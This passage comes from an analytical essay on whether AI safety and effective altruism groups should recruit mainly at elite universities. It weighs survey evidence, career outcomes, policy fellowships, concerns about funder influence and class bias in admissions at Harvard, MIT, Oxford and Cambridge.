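The premise has stronger support in Britain. *Elitist Britain 2025*, a report for the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust (Holt-White, Latham and colleagues, 2025), found that 21% of people in leading positions had attended Oxford or Cambridge, compared with less than 1% of the population. The share again varies by position.

| Position | Attended Oxford or Cambridge |
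|---|---|
| Senior judges | 75% |
| Permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head government departments) | 66% |
| Shadow cabinet | 56% |
| Diplomats | 44% |
| Cabinet | 39% |
| Senior staff of think tanks | 37% |
| Special advisers to ministers | 33% |
| Members of Parliament | 20% |
| Chief executives of fast-growing technology firms | 17% |
| Members of the Welsh parliament | 8% |
| Trade union leaders | 2% |
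| Members of the Scottish Parliament | 1% |

Oxbridge graduates are most common among the judges, officials and party leaders at the centre of national government. Their share of MPs barely changed when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, so a recruiter at either university can expect to meet some future MPs whichever party wins. About 130 MPs attended Oxford or Cambridge, which together admit about 7,000 undergraduates a year. If MPs serve for ten years on average, roughly one student in 500 enters Parliament, which is much better odds than in the American example.

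But these people were students decades ago, and the pattern may be weakening. The Oxbridge share of leading positions was 24% in 2019. People who went from a comprehensive school to a university outside the Russell Group, an association of research universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge, now hold 16% of leading positions, up from 12%.

### From a student group to high office

A student who takes an introductory course may come to think AI is dangerous and still think so as a minister 25 years later. The minister may also remember who to call, hire people from their old student group, or take seriously a warning that colleagues dismiss.

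Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, attended a Sutton Trust summer school while at a comprehensive and told Holt-White and colleagues that it changed her life by showing her that university was possible. She went on to Oxford, worked in Downing Street and entered Parliament in 2019. The summer school helped her get to university, but she had wanted to be a politician from a young age. An AI safety group needs more influence than that, because its members have to keep a particular set of beliefs and act on them in office.

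The value today of recruiting a future leader can be written as

value = P × K × V × dᵗ

P is the chance that the student reaches the office, K is the chance that they still care about AI safety and act on it, V is the good they could then do, and t is the number of years until they get there. The last factor, d, is the fraction of value that remains after a one-year delay. The figures on leaders' education concern only P. There can be little evidence about K yet, because the oldest student groups began around 2009 and their first members are only now in their late thirties.

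CEA's estimate of an organiser's worth used a discount rate of 20%, so each year's work counts for 80% as much as the same work a year earlier. At that rate, the work of someone who is 20 now and becomes a minister at 45 keeps only 0.4% of its value (0.8²⁵), compared with 51% for someone who takes a staff job at 23 (0.8³). To match the staff member, the minister would have to do about 135 times as much good each year, even before allowing for the small chance of becoming a minister. In CEA's calculation, the first ten years of a 40-year career account for 89% of its value, and few graduates hold high office in their twenties. The discount rate therefore weakens the case for CEA's main criterion for choosing universities.

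At a rate of 5%, the minister's work would keep 28% of its value, so the minister would need to do only about three times as much good as the staff member. The argument therefore depends on when the important decisions about AI will be made. Someone who expects them to be made over several decades can reasonably recruit students who may become ministers. But Zabel, who made the best-known case for recruiting at top universities, now leads Coefficient Giving's planning for transformative AI within a few years. If it arrives that soon, today's students would matter mainly as researchers and junior staff.

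### Fellowships and staff jobs

Funders who expect advanced AI soon can pay to place people in policy jobs now. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

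Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed Horizon's policy fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This is weak evidence that the fellowship changed their plans, because Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and applicants probably already wanted policy careers. It does show that such a fellowship can put people in government within a year or two.

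Other organisations are expanding in the same way. GovAI (2026), a think tank founded in 2016, opened a permanent office in Washington because it considers the next few years critical for American AI policy. It started two programmes there to train policy staff and hopes to expand its American research team from five people to dozens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes the latest group of fellows, who will work on subjects such as how the government evaluates AI models before using them. GovAI also runs fellowships in Britain, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from various professions and academic disciplines.

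This route weakens the case for choosing campuses by the fame of their graduates. A fellowship's managers can select a 35-year-old engineer from any university on their record, instead of guessing what a first-year student will become. Student groups may still supply some applicants. But in London, recent Oxford or Cambridge graduates may have an advantage even in junior political jobs, because people often share openings for special advisers within existing networks.

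### What the press reported

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on recruiting at Stanford in an article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). According to the article, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI. The money funded think tanks, prizes, research and a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year for student leaders. The Post described the plan as sending young people into leading companies to press for change from the inside, which applies the influence premise to business.

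Much of the article was about Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI safety group in 2022. Mukobi's public plan was to recruit widely, "funnel" the most promising students onwards, and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". An email inviting students to the group's seminar did not mention effective altruism. Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's work on AI ethics, complained that the movement had "hijacked" a conversation that should include present harms such as racist algorithms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that those harms also deserved a response, and that the foundation had chosen risks others were neglecting. About 100 students, a small part of the university, had completed the group's discussion courses.

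A Politico investigation, summarised in Fortune (October 2023), found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from rules on more immediate harms.

Later stories concerned possible conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, then in the Biden White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic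 but moved the stake to his charity in 2025.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan was already a specialist when the White House hired him, so his case is evidence of what money for think tanks can achieve, but weak evidence about student groups.

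By September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) link the attacks to the administration's resistance to AI regulation. They add that the movement is easy to caricature as elitist because its members are mostly young, white, male and highly educated. Recruiting at Harvard and Oxford makes this even easier, but a movement that favoured regulation would probably have angered these officials wherever its members had studied.

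### Influence without accountability

Voters who can remove a senator have no such power over the foundation that trained the senator's adviser. Suppose a funder persuades a student at 19, supports the student's first job, and benefits 20 years later when that person writes a regulation. Even if everyone followed the rules and acted in good faith, a few donors have gained more say over policy than other citizens, through a commitment that the public may know nothing about. Recruiting mainly at universities whose graduates already hold much of the power adds to an existing inequality.

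This can also harm the policy itself. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows might be serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. Opponents can make that charge against a sensible rule as easily as a bad one, and officials then have to defend their careers as well as the rule.

Defenders can reply that every cause recruits in places where people have influence or may gain it. Political parties enrol teenagers, and Trott joined the Conservatives in her teens. Legislators also need people who understand AI. Horizon says its fellows hold a range of political views, that it doesn't select them for ideology, and that their host offices direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and against predictions of catastrophe.

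The reply is convincing about recruiting in general, but it doesn't address the worry about money. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, objects that fellows work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Senator Jim Banks, for instance, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. Banks may have wanted the bill anyway and chosen to host the fellow for that reason.

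If more offices asked for a fellow than Horizon could supply, a lottery could decide which ones got one. Researchers could then distinguish expertise from capture by comparing the bills and amendments later produced by offices with and without a fellow. Better-informed drafting both for and against the funder's known positions would support Horizon's account, while a consistent shift towards those positions would support the critics, especially if fellows with other sponsors caused no such shift. Horizon could also let outsiders compare the views of accepted and rejected applicants.

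Such a study would take a few years, but a similar test of student groups would have to wait until their members reached high office. In the meantime, groups could tell newcomers who pays for the dinners and what the funder hopes they will go on to do. Even then, donors would have more influence than other people. A congressional office that can't afford a technical specialist will still be tempted to accept one paid by a foundation, and Congress could remove that temptation by paying for specialists itself.

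## What student groups at selective universities have achieved

Some former members of student groups now work in AI safety, though few have had time to reach senior positions. Most of the evidence on how the groups affected them comes from two surveys by the groups' main funder and from the groups' own counts of participants and jobs.

### Impact points in the 2020 survey

In its 2020 survey of people with promising careers, Open Philanthropy listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and asked how each had affected the good that respondents expected to do. It totalled the answers for each influence in "impact points", adding one for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", and subtracting the same amounts for the matching answers about hindrance. Respondents could give the highest or the lowest rating no more than three times.

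It also calculated a weighted total, because it thought some respondents' careers would do much more good than others. If r is a person's rating and w is the weight Open Philanthropy gave that person, then

weighted points = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Someone with a weight of 100 who said a group had slightly helped counted as much as someone with a weight of 10 who said it had helped a lot. The weights were guesses. Rose explains that one adviser assigned all 217 based on career histories, plans and colleagues' comments, that other advisers proposed different numbers where they disagreed, and that Open Philanthropy averaged the numbers. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher, so a handful of people could change the weighted results a good deal.

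Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local effective altruism group, and respondents mentioned 66 groups in all. The table, whose rows overlap, shows how Open Philanthropy divided the groups' points.

| Groups | Share of groups' points | Share of groups' weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
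| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had more than two-thirds of the university groups' points, with or without weighting. Weighting lowered the share of the other 11 universities in the top 15 from 12% to 8% and raised the share of universities outside the top 15 from 8% to 15%, so it did not favour selective universities in general. Berkeley, just below the cutoff, supplied about four of those 15 percentage points. A funder who had worked only at the top 15 would have missed about a fifth of university groups' weighted points.

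The percentages also cover only the credit given to groups. Local groups of every kind counted as one of the 34 influences, and no influence received more than 10% of all impact points, so the four leading groups together received at most about 5% of the total. Groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents named their main influences without a list, but fourth or seventh when respondents worked from a list.

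### Problems with the ratings

The choice of whom to invite is a bigger concern than non-response, since 217 of the 242 people invited took part. Some of the advisers who suggested people worked for organisations that respondents then rated. Some were specialists in building up the movement, so the "promising careers" included running groups and similar projects. A group could therefore score well partly by producing people who went on to run groups.

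Many respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them in. That is a benefit, but a group needs only a few organisers, so these respondents' ratings are weak evidence of how much it helps an ordinary member.

The four leading groups had an advantage from being older, and weighting may have added to it. Rose notes that people who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had time to do something impressive. This may explain some of the four groups' rise from 44% to 53%.

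Respondents were not always consistent either. Rose checked 50 of them in detail and found that about ten had named one organisation, work or meeting place among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one as a top influence when they saw the list. Rose suspects that respondents who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

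### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, and people at the start of their careers. Each listed, without prompting, the four things that had mattered most to their career, which could include a partner or their own curiosity. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 82 people (25%) named a university group. 80,000 Hours was next with 66, followed by the movement's conferences with 38 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with 37.

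This is the best evidence that student groups matter to people who now work in the field. The question was open-ended and respondents could name a partner or parent, so a student society was not an easy answer to get. But Bergal warns that Open Philanthropy recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022. The published results also don't separate Harvard's group from one at a state university, so they support student groups in general but don't show which campuses to choose.

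Bergal also asked several people whose work looked successful how they had entered the field. Gabriel Wu joined a weekly dinner discussion as a first-year student at Harvard, later directed the AI safety group there and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Wu thinks the older students' encouragement to apply for things was "pretty counterfactual". Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, guesses that having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously saved perhaps six months and led to a summer fellowship. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, ranks a group at the University of Queensland as the top influence on his career. CEA never made Queensland a focus university.

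Both surveys leave out people who were put off by a group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former member of Columbia's effective altruism group explains why they left the movement, citing poor standards of reasoning, retreats that can be manipulative, and harm from paying organisers. A full account of a group's effect would subtract the useful work such people might have done if they had first met the ideas elsewhere.

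### Results at Harvard and MIT

CEA measures a group's output by the number of "highly engaged" people it produces. To qualify, a person must understand the movement's principles, reason well about them and have taken significant action, such as changing their career plans. In 2021 CEA set a benchmark of eight such people per campus per year, and said the leading campuses already produced eight to ten. Because a change of plans counts as action, a student can qualify before doing any useful work.

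In the autumn of 2022, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT grew from about 15 students reading papers together into two large organisations. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, their introductory course had more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending near the end of the semester. A smaller course on AI governance kept 14 of its 15 participants. Two retreats drew 85 people, and several at each said they had become much more likely to work in the field.

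More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, which comes to at least two hours a week for every participant who stayed on the main course. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the subject, and most were doctoral students, so few universities could supply such a team.

Students dropped out of the AI safety group at MIT at a much higher rate than at Harvard. The organisers suspected that the causes at MIT were a late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together, or a dislike of reading groups. MIT has a much higher concentration of mathematical talent than Harvard, so the density of able students did not determine how many stayed.

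In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard group had 35 members from the two universities and about 50 other students on its course. The following year the group said its members had released more than 24 papers and policy works in one summer. AISST (2024) lists work by undergraduates. Rowan Wang, who had just finished freshman year at Harvard, helped develop a method that interrupts a language model when it begins to form a harmful answer. Carson Ezell was a lead author of a paper arguing that auditors can't judge an AI system's safety from its inputs and outputs alone.

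But three researchers who already had doctorates contributed to about half the works on the list. One of them was a Harvard postdoc whose papers included three on medical scans. Many of these authors would have published that summer without a student group, so the list is better evidence of whom the group attracts than of how much it adds to their research.

The career outcomes of MIT's group are similarly hard to interpret. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood and the American government's AI standards centre among the places where members and alumni have worked, but gives no numbers for each. Membership is open to independent researchers and students from other Boston-area universities, and applicants need to have taken the introductory course or have equivalent experience. Some of these members may already have been heading for such jobs when they joined,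 and some never studied at MIT.

### Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech was never a focus university, but it has produced similar numbers. The table compares Georgia Tech's technical introductory course with the one at Harvard and MIT, using figures from Khire and colleagues.

| Technical introductory course | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Georgia Tech, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 230 | 238 |
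| Accepted or enrolled | about 130 | about 126 |
| Share who stayed | about 46% | about 50% |

Harvard and MIT reached these numbers in one semester, while Georgia Tech took two. Georgia Tech also had the advantage of recruiting three years later, when far more students had heard of the risks from AI. Its course was open to people outside the university, and fewer than half of those it accepted were undergraduates.

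More than 15 of the group's members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year. Members' destinations included MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Horizon and the Georgia House of Representatives. One student was helping to run the group within about a week of having dinner with an organiser, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The group's less selective efforts did badly. Of about 40 people who joined its programme for learning technical skills quickly, two still work with the group. It expects publishable results from only two of the six research projects it set up for graduates of the course, because participants and managers ran short of time. Mentors were also scarce. The group's account of the previous year, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, says no professors at Georgia Tech had been actively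 interested in AI safety. By 2026 at least six had promised to contribute to a research centre.

Khire and colleagues call 2025–26 an "outlier year". Dozens of universities have AI safety groups, and in any year one of them is likely to do unusually well, partly by luck. They also note that nearly everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field was interested in AI safety early on. The group may have done more to find such people and introduce them to employers than to change anyone's mind.

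The success of Georgia Tech's group is good evidence that CEA's list left out promising campuses. But Georgia Tech is one of the country's leading engineering universities, and most of its students are strong in mathematics, so its example is weak evidence that groups can succeed at universities with few such students.

### A failed group in Mississippi

The most commonly cited example against a broader approach is a group at the University of Mississippi, which has about 20,000 undergraduates. In 2019 a student there started an effective altruism group and worked on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week. The student put up posters, ran a stall at the freshers' fair, got the group into the honours college newsletter, spoke in classes with 150 to 200 students in all, and offered free pizza. But too few people came for the group to last into a second semester, and about half of the regulars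 were members of the debating society.

The organiser had heard that students at more prestigious universities came readily to such events and volunteered to help, and guessed that the share of students who might take to effective altruism was five to 20 times as high there. The guess rests on one failure and secondhand accounts, but the organiser had direct experience of the work and reason to want a different answer.

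The failure has other possible causes. The person who had promised to help run the group dropped out, the organiser had three semesters left and a thesis to write, and the pandemic closed the campus the following term. The organiser had not heard of retreats or introductory fellowships, which the Harvard and MIT groups consider central to their success. The group promoted effective altruism three years before ChatGPT was released, so its experience may not apply to an AI safety group today.

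Student groups at selective universities have also had failures. Stanford's effective altruism group lapsed twice in ten years, which nobody attributed to a lack of suitable students. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organiser at Oxford describes how hard it was to find anyone to put up posters and set out rooms. Princeton had no paid organiser in November 2021, but *College students you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026) reports that more than 130 people signed up for Princeton's online summer course in 2026.

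Whether a group starts can also depend on chance. The University of British Columbia had a strong computer science department but no visible AI safety community until two students, Lucy and Josh, met organisers from other universities at a three-day workshop. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they say the meeting convinced them that they could start a group. Mississippi and Georgia Tech differed in their students, organisers, subject and year, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the campus.

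### Kairos's count of jobs

The largest published count of placements comes from Kairos, which in 2026 identified about 80 participants in its programmes who later got full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It used an AI agent to look up everyone in its records, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos counted only jobs at organisations it considered committed to the mission, so it regards the figure as conservative.

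The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, an open remote programme that expects to accept more than 500 people in its latest round. Kairos has not said how many of the 80 belonged to a campus group or where they studied. The figure therefore can't support a preference for selective universities, and it may partly support open programmes.

Kairos believes it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of the 80. It bases this on surveys before and after its programmes, and on many of the 80 having dealt with no other AI safety organisation. But someone who found Kairos first might otherwise have found MATS or an online course a few months later. This has probably become more likely as interest has grown. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

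### What ten recruits are worth

CEA valued ten recruits at $80 million by assuming that each would create $2 million of value a year and taking off a fifth for each year of delay. A 20% discount rate more commonly means that $1.20 next year is worth $1 today. On that definition, forty years of work are worth almost five years' output instead of four, and the ten recruits are worth about $100 million.

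That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the counterfactual share, the part of the value that would not exist without the organiser. CEA also expected some delay before recruits began their most valuable work. The table starts from $80 million and shows the effects of the counterfactual share and of an example three-year delay.

| Counterfactual share | Value of ten recruits | Value if their best work starts three years later |
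|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | $41 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $8 million | $4 million |

A share of 10% is not especially pessimistic. Brewer guessed that friends at Oxford had saved about six months. At CEA's discount rate, starting a career six months sooner accounts for about 11% of its value (1 − 0.8^0.5), so a group that only speeds people up belongs near the bottom of the table.

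Whether $4 million is a good return depends on what the group costs. CEA told a commenter in 2021 that it would probably fund a campus that could make good use of $3 million a year, but spending that much would leave little margin. Actual groups have cost less. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a grant of $1.17 million in October 2024 to run the Harvard and MIT groups together. On CEA's figures, one person who would otherwise never have entered the field is worth $8 million, almost seven times that grant. If such a person creates $200,000 of value a year instead of $2 million, the two groups would need two of them to cover the grant.

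The $2 million figure comes from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours for people in the most impactful jobs, and CEA applied it to every highly engaged graduate of a group. If impact is heavy-tailed, most of the ten will create far less value than the average, and one may create most of the total. A few years' results could therefore be a poor guide to a group's value.

The estimate alone also gives no reason to prefer a selective campus. If a group at a selective university has ten recruits and a counterfactual share of 25%, it adds 2.5 careers, while a group at a less selective one with three recruits and a share of 80% adds 2.4. The share could be lower at a selective university because a Harvard student, for example, is more likely to hear about AI safety without a group. Nobody has measured the share at either kind of university.

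### The missing experiment

To measure how student groups affect careers, a funder would have to choose at random where to start them. It could pair universities of similar size, selectivity and strength in computer science, pay for an organiser at one university in each pair, and leave the other without a group for several years. Researchers would then need to follow students at both universities, including those who never joined a group. They could ask all new computer science students for permission to check what jobs they hold five years later.

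Suppose two students a year would enter the field from a typical campus without a group, and a group doubles this. Twelve pairs of universities would then give about an 80% chance of detecting the effect among one year's students. If the starting figure were one student every two years, the researchers would need 47 pairs, or 12 pairs and four years of students. These are minimums, because they assume that the universities in each pair differ only by chance. The researchers would need still more pairs to learn whether groups achieve more at selective universities than elsewhere. Harvard and MIT already have groups, so the funder could randomly assign only extra support there, such as another organiser.

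Funders have had opportunities to run randomised trials. CEA once ran a starter programme with 81 groups from more than 20 countries, and could have drawn lots to decide which groups got intensive mentoring first. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's 36 priority campuses could be paired for a similar trial, although some of the 18 pairs would be badly matched.

A single group could run a smaller test with its introductory course. Georgia Tech had 150 applications for about 58 places on its technical course in the autumn of 2025, and Khire and colleagues say that selection is noisy and that they turned away several excellent people. They could admit the clearest cases and choose among the rest by lottery. A group might lose very little by doing this, since Yale's effective altruism group, which once had 80 applicants for 16 places, stopped recommending its own selection process after finding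 that it did not predict who became engaged. If Harvard and Georgia Tech both ran lotteries and followed everyone who entered them, they could compare how much the same course changed students' careers at each university, though only for students who applied.

No evaluation of AI safety groups from 2025 or 2026 appears to come close to this. Kairos and Georgia Tech counted their successes without a comparison group. CEA reported on its pilot universities alongside other groups, but it gave the pilot universities more help. A training programme called Future Academy compared its fellows with its 30 best rejected applicants. The rejected applicants scored 40% lower on the programme's final measure, but only 14 of the 30 replied, and they had presumably looked weaker than the fellows when they applied.

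The closest recent study design comes from outside AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley has registered a randomised trial of volunteering abroad, *How Do International Service-learning Programs Change Students' Minds and Paths?* (2025), which is due to run until May 2027. Funders of AI safety groups need to answer the same question about those groups.

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database where field-building organisations will share information about consenting participants and job applicants. Kairos hopes to use it to track what programmes achieve. The database would make it much easier to follow members' careers, but it would mostly omit students at universities without a group, so researchers would have to find them separately.

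## Social class and admission to selective universities

A student group can recruit only people its university has already admitted. If admission favours the rich, so will the group, whatever its organisers intend. Critics within effective altruism have objected that such recruiting is unfair and that it wastes talent. These objections need different evidence, because the first is about how two equally able students fare and the second is about what a funder could have achieved with the same money elsewhere.

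### Family income at the American universities

In 2017 Raj Chetty and four other economists used tax records to work out the family incomes of nearly all American college students. Of the students at Ivy-Plus colleges who were born in the early 1980s, 14.5% came from the richest 1% of families and 13.5% from the poorer half.

The four American universities where recruiting has been most intense differ considerably in their students' family income. Among students born in 1991, 67% at Harvard came from the richest fifth of families, compared with 66% at Stanford, 61% at MIT and 54% at Berkeley. The median family income was about $169,000 at Harvard and $120,000 at Berkeley. Even at Berkeley, the richest fifth had more than two and a half times its proportional share of places. Across the Ivy-Plus colleges, about 42% of students have parents in the top 5% by income, according to City Journal.

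Recent announcements suggest that the class makeup of selective universities is changing rapidly, but changes to financial aid rules may explain part of this. About 25% of the 1,414 first-year students who entered Princeton in autumn 2026 are eligible for Pell Grants, the federal grants for lower-income students, according to Princeton University's *Princeton welcomes Class of 2030 that reflects continuing commitment to socio-economic diversity* (2026). However, Congress's looser rules for Pell Grants took effect in 2024, so more students now qualify nationwide. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Class of 2029 Reflects Shifts in Racial Makeup After Affirmative Action Ends* quotes a statement that nearly half the class will pay no tuition, but Harvard now waives tuition for families earning up to $200,000 a year, far above the national median.

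Chalkbeat (2026), an education news site, avoids the effect of the rule change by looking at the neighbourhoods students come from. At nearly 200 highly selective colleges, the share from lower-income neighbourhoods rose from 13.2% in 2019 to 13.4% in 2025. About three-quarters came from the two richest groups of neighbourhoods, only one percentage point fewer than in 2019. A neighbourhood is an imperfect guide to a family's income, and 200 colleges is a much wider group than the Ivy-Plus, so Princeton may well have changed more than the average. However, none of the universities that had advertised record Pell numbers gave Chalkbeat other data to support them.

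A university can also enroll more lower-income students by drawing them away from other universities. The American Talent Initiative, a group of colleges with high graduation rates, set out in 2016 to add 50,000 low- and middle-income students across about 350 such colleges. Its members made progress, but the colleges that had not joined enrolled fewer and fewer of these students, and the initiative dropped the goal in 2024.

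### State schools and regions at Oxford and Cambridge

British universities report students' school type more often than their family income. At Oxford, 66.5% of the British students who entered in 2025 came from state schools, down from 68.2% in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026). At Cambridge the figure was 72.5%. Private schools educate about 6.4% of British pupils, but their share of Oxford's British entrants is roughly five times that. About a fifth of entrants at each university came from deprived areas, slightly fewer than in 2021. Only 6.6% of Oxford's entrants had been eligible for free school meals, while about a quarter of pupils in English state schools now qualify.

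The broad category "state school" includes grammar schools, which select their pupils by examination at 11 and educate about 5% of England's secondary pupils. The table shows British applicants to Cambridge in the 2024 admissions round by type of school. The data are from the University of Cambridge's *Undergraduate Admissions Statistics* (2025).

| School | Applicants | Offers | Accepted | Share of those accepted | Success rate |
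|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 5,208 | 1,178 | 830 | 31% | 16% |
| Grammar | 2,691 | 807 | 657 | 25% | 24% |
| Sixth-form college | 1,742 | 464 | 366 | 14% | 21% |
| Further education college | 433 | 75 | 44 | 2% | 10% |
| Private | 3,593 | 901 | 776 | 29% | 22% |

Private and grammar schools together supplied more than half of the students. Applicants from comprehensives were nearly as likely as those from private schools to get an offer (23% against 25%), but much more likely to lose or decline it. Among applicants with offers, 70% of those from comprehensives ended up with a place, compared with 86% of those from private schools.

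This matters most in mathematics, one of the subjects AI safety recruiters care about. State schools supplied 83% of Cambridge's British applicants in mathematics, 79% of the offers and 71% of the students accepted. About 40% of state-school applicants with an offer got a place, compared with about 63% of those from private schools. Cambridge usually makes its mathematics offers conditional on an extra examination called STEP. Schools vary widely in how well they can prepare pupils for it, which probably explains much of the difference. In computer science, by contrast, state schools supplied 80% of both British applicants and British entrants, though the course took only 141 of its 1,863 applicants from all countries.

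Regional differences in Cambridge's British intake are mainly due to differences in how many people apply. London and the South East have little more than a quarter of the country's population, but they supplied 49% of the British applicants and 51% of the British students. The North East had the highest success rate of any region, at 22%, but sent only 304 applicants.

In 2024, Cambridge also rejected 5,617 British applicants who went on to get at least an A* and two As at A level, the school-leaving examinations. That is twice the number of British students it accepted. Like SAT scores, these grades set a fairly low bar, so they don't show that the rejected applicants were as good as the successful ones. But a funder who recruits in Britain only at Oxford and Cambridge will miss thousands of students a year who had the grades and the ambition to apply.

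### How admission favours rich applicants

Rich children get better test scores on average, so a college that admitted students on scores alone would still have a wealthy student body. To separate out the effect of admissions, Chetty and colleagues compared applicants with equal scores. Those whose parents earned more than $611,000, which put them in the top 1%, went to Ivy-Plus colleges at over double the rate of those with middle-class parents, who earned $91,000 to $114,000.

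Some of this gap comes from students' choices about where to apply and which offer to accept. About two-thirds comes from the colleges' admissions decisions. The colleges were 58% more likely to admit an applicant from the top 1% than a middle-class applicant with the same scores. Chetty and colleagues divided that advantage among three causes. The table combines their two sets of figures to show how much each stage contributes to the total attendance gap.

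| Source of the gap | Share of the gap in attendance |
|---|---|
| Rich students are more likely to apply | 20% |
| Colleges prefer the children of their own graduates ("legacies") | about 31% |
| Rich applicants get higher ratings for activities, leadership and other non-academic qualities | about 21% |
| Colleges recruit athletes, who tend to be richer | about 16% |
| Rich students are more likely to accept an offer | 12% |

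Legacy applicants from the richest 1% were five times as likely to get in as the average applicant with similar scores, ratings and demographic characteristics, and legacy applicants from outside the richest 10% were three times as likely. Other Ivy-Plus colleges did not favour these same applicants, which suggests that the legacy advantage does not come from strengths missing from the data.

Non-academic ratings depend heavily on the applicant's school. Among applicants who were not legacies and had equal scores and parental incomes, those from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as those from public schools in rich neighbourhoods. The private-school applicants had much higher non-academic ratings but no higher academic ones. A private school can offer more clubs and teams, and its teachers may have more time to write about each pupil.

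Chetty and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the effect of the college itself, legacies, athletes and applicants with high non-academic ratings were no more likely than comparable applicants to reach the top 1% of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work at a prestigious firm, and on some measures were less likely. Test scores and academic ratings strongly predicted these outcomes. None of the outcomes is research, and an applicant who had run a large club might make a better founder of an organisation than a top scorer would. But a funder who treats a Harvard degree as a sign of research ability is partly relying on a judgement about applicants' sporting ability and parentage.

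The severity of the problem varies by campus. At flagship public universities, including Berkeley, applicants with equal scores had nearly the same chance of admission whatever their parents earned. Berkeley's students are richer than average because richer people are more likely to apply and tend to have higher scores. MIT, which has the greatest concentration of mathematical talent, gives no preference to the children of graduates, and neither do Oxford and Cambridge. Among the six main campuses, the complaint about legacy preference therefore applies to Harvard and Stanford.

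Ending these preferences would leave most of the class unchanged, even at the colleges that have them. Chetty and colleagues estimate that removing all three would raise the share of students from outside the richest 5% by about nine percentage points, or roughly 145 students in a class of 1,650. Students from the richest 5% would still fill about a third of the places.

That puts a rough limit on how much the preferences reduce the number of potential recruits at the same campus. Suppose 5% of the class, or about 82 students, are good enough for AI safety research, and none of the 145 students admitted because of the preferences are among them. If their replacements were twice as likely as the average student to qualify, the number would rise by 14 or 15, to about 97. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the difference between MIT and Harvard in the Putnam Competition. The preferences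 can therefore be very unfair to the applicants they exclude without greatly reducing the density of talent on campus.

### Able students who never apply

Caroline Hoxby and Christopher Avery reported in 2013 on students from the poorest quarter of American families who had scored in the top tenth on the SAT or ACT and had an average grade of at least A−. Only 8% applied to college as richer students with the same record did, by including some colleges that matched their scores. More than half applied to none that came close, which economists call undermatching, although selective colleges would often have cost them less than the local one after financial aid.

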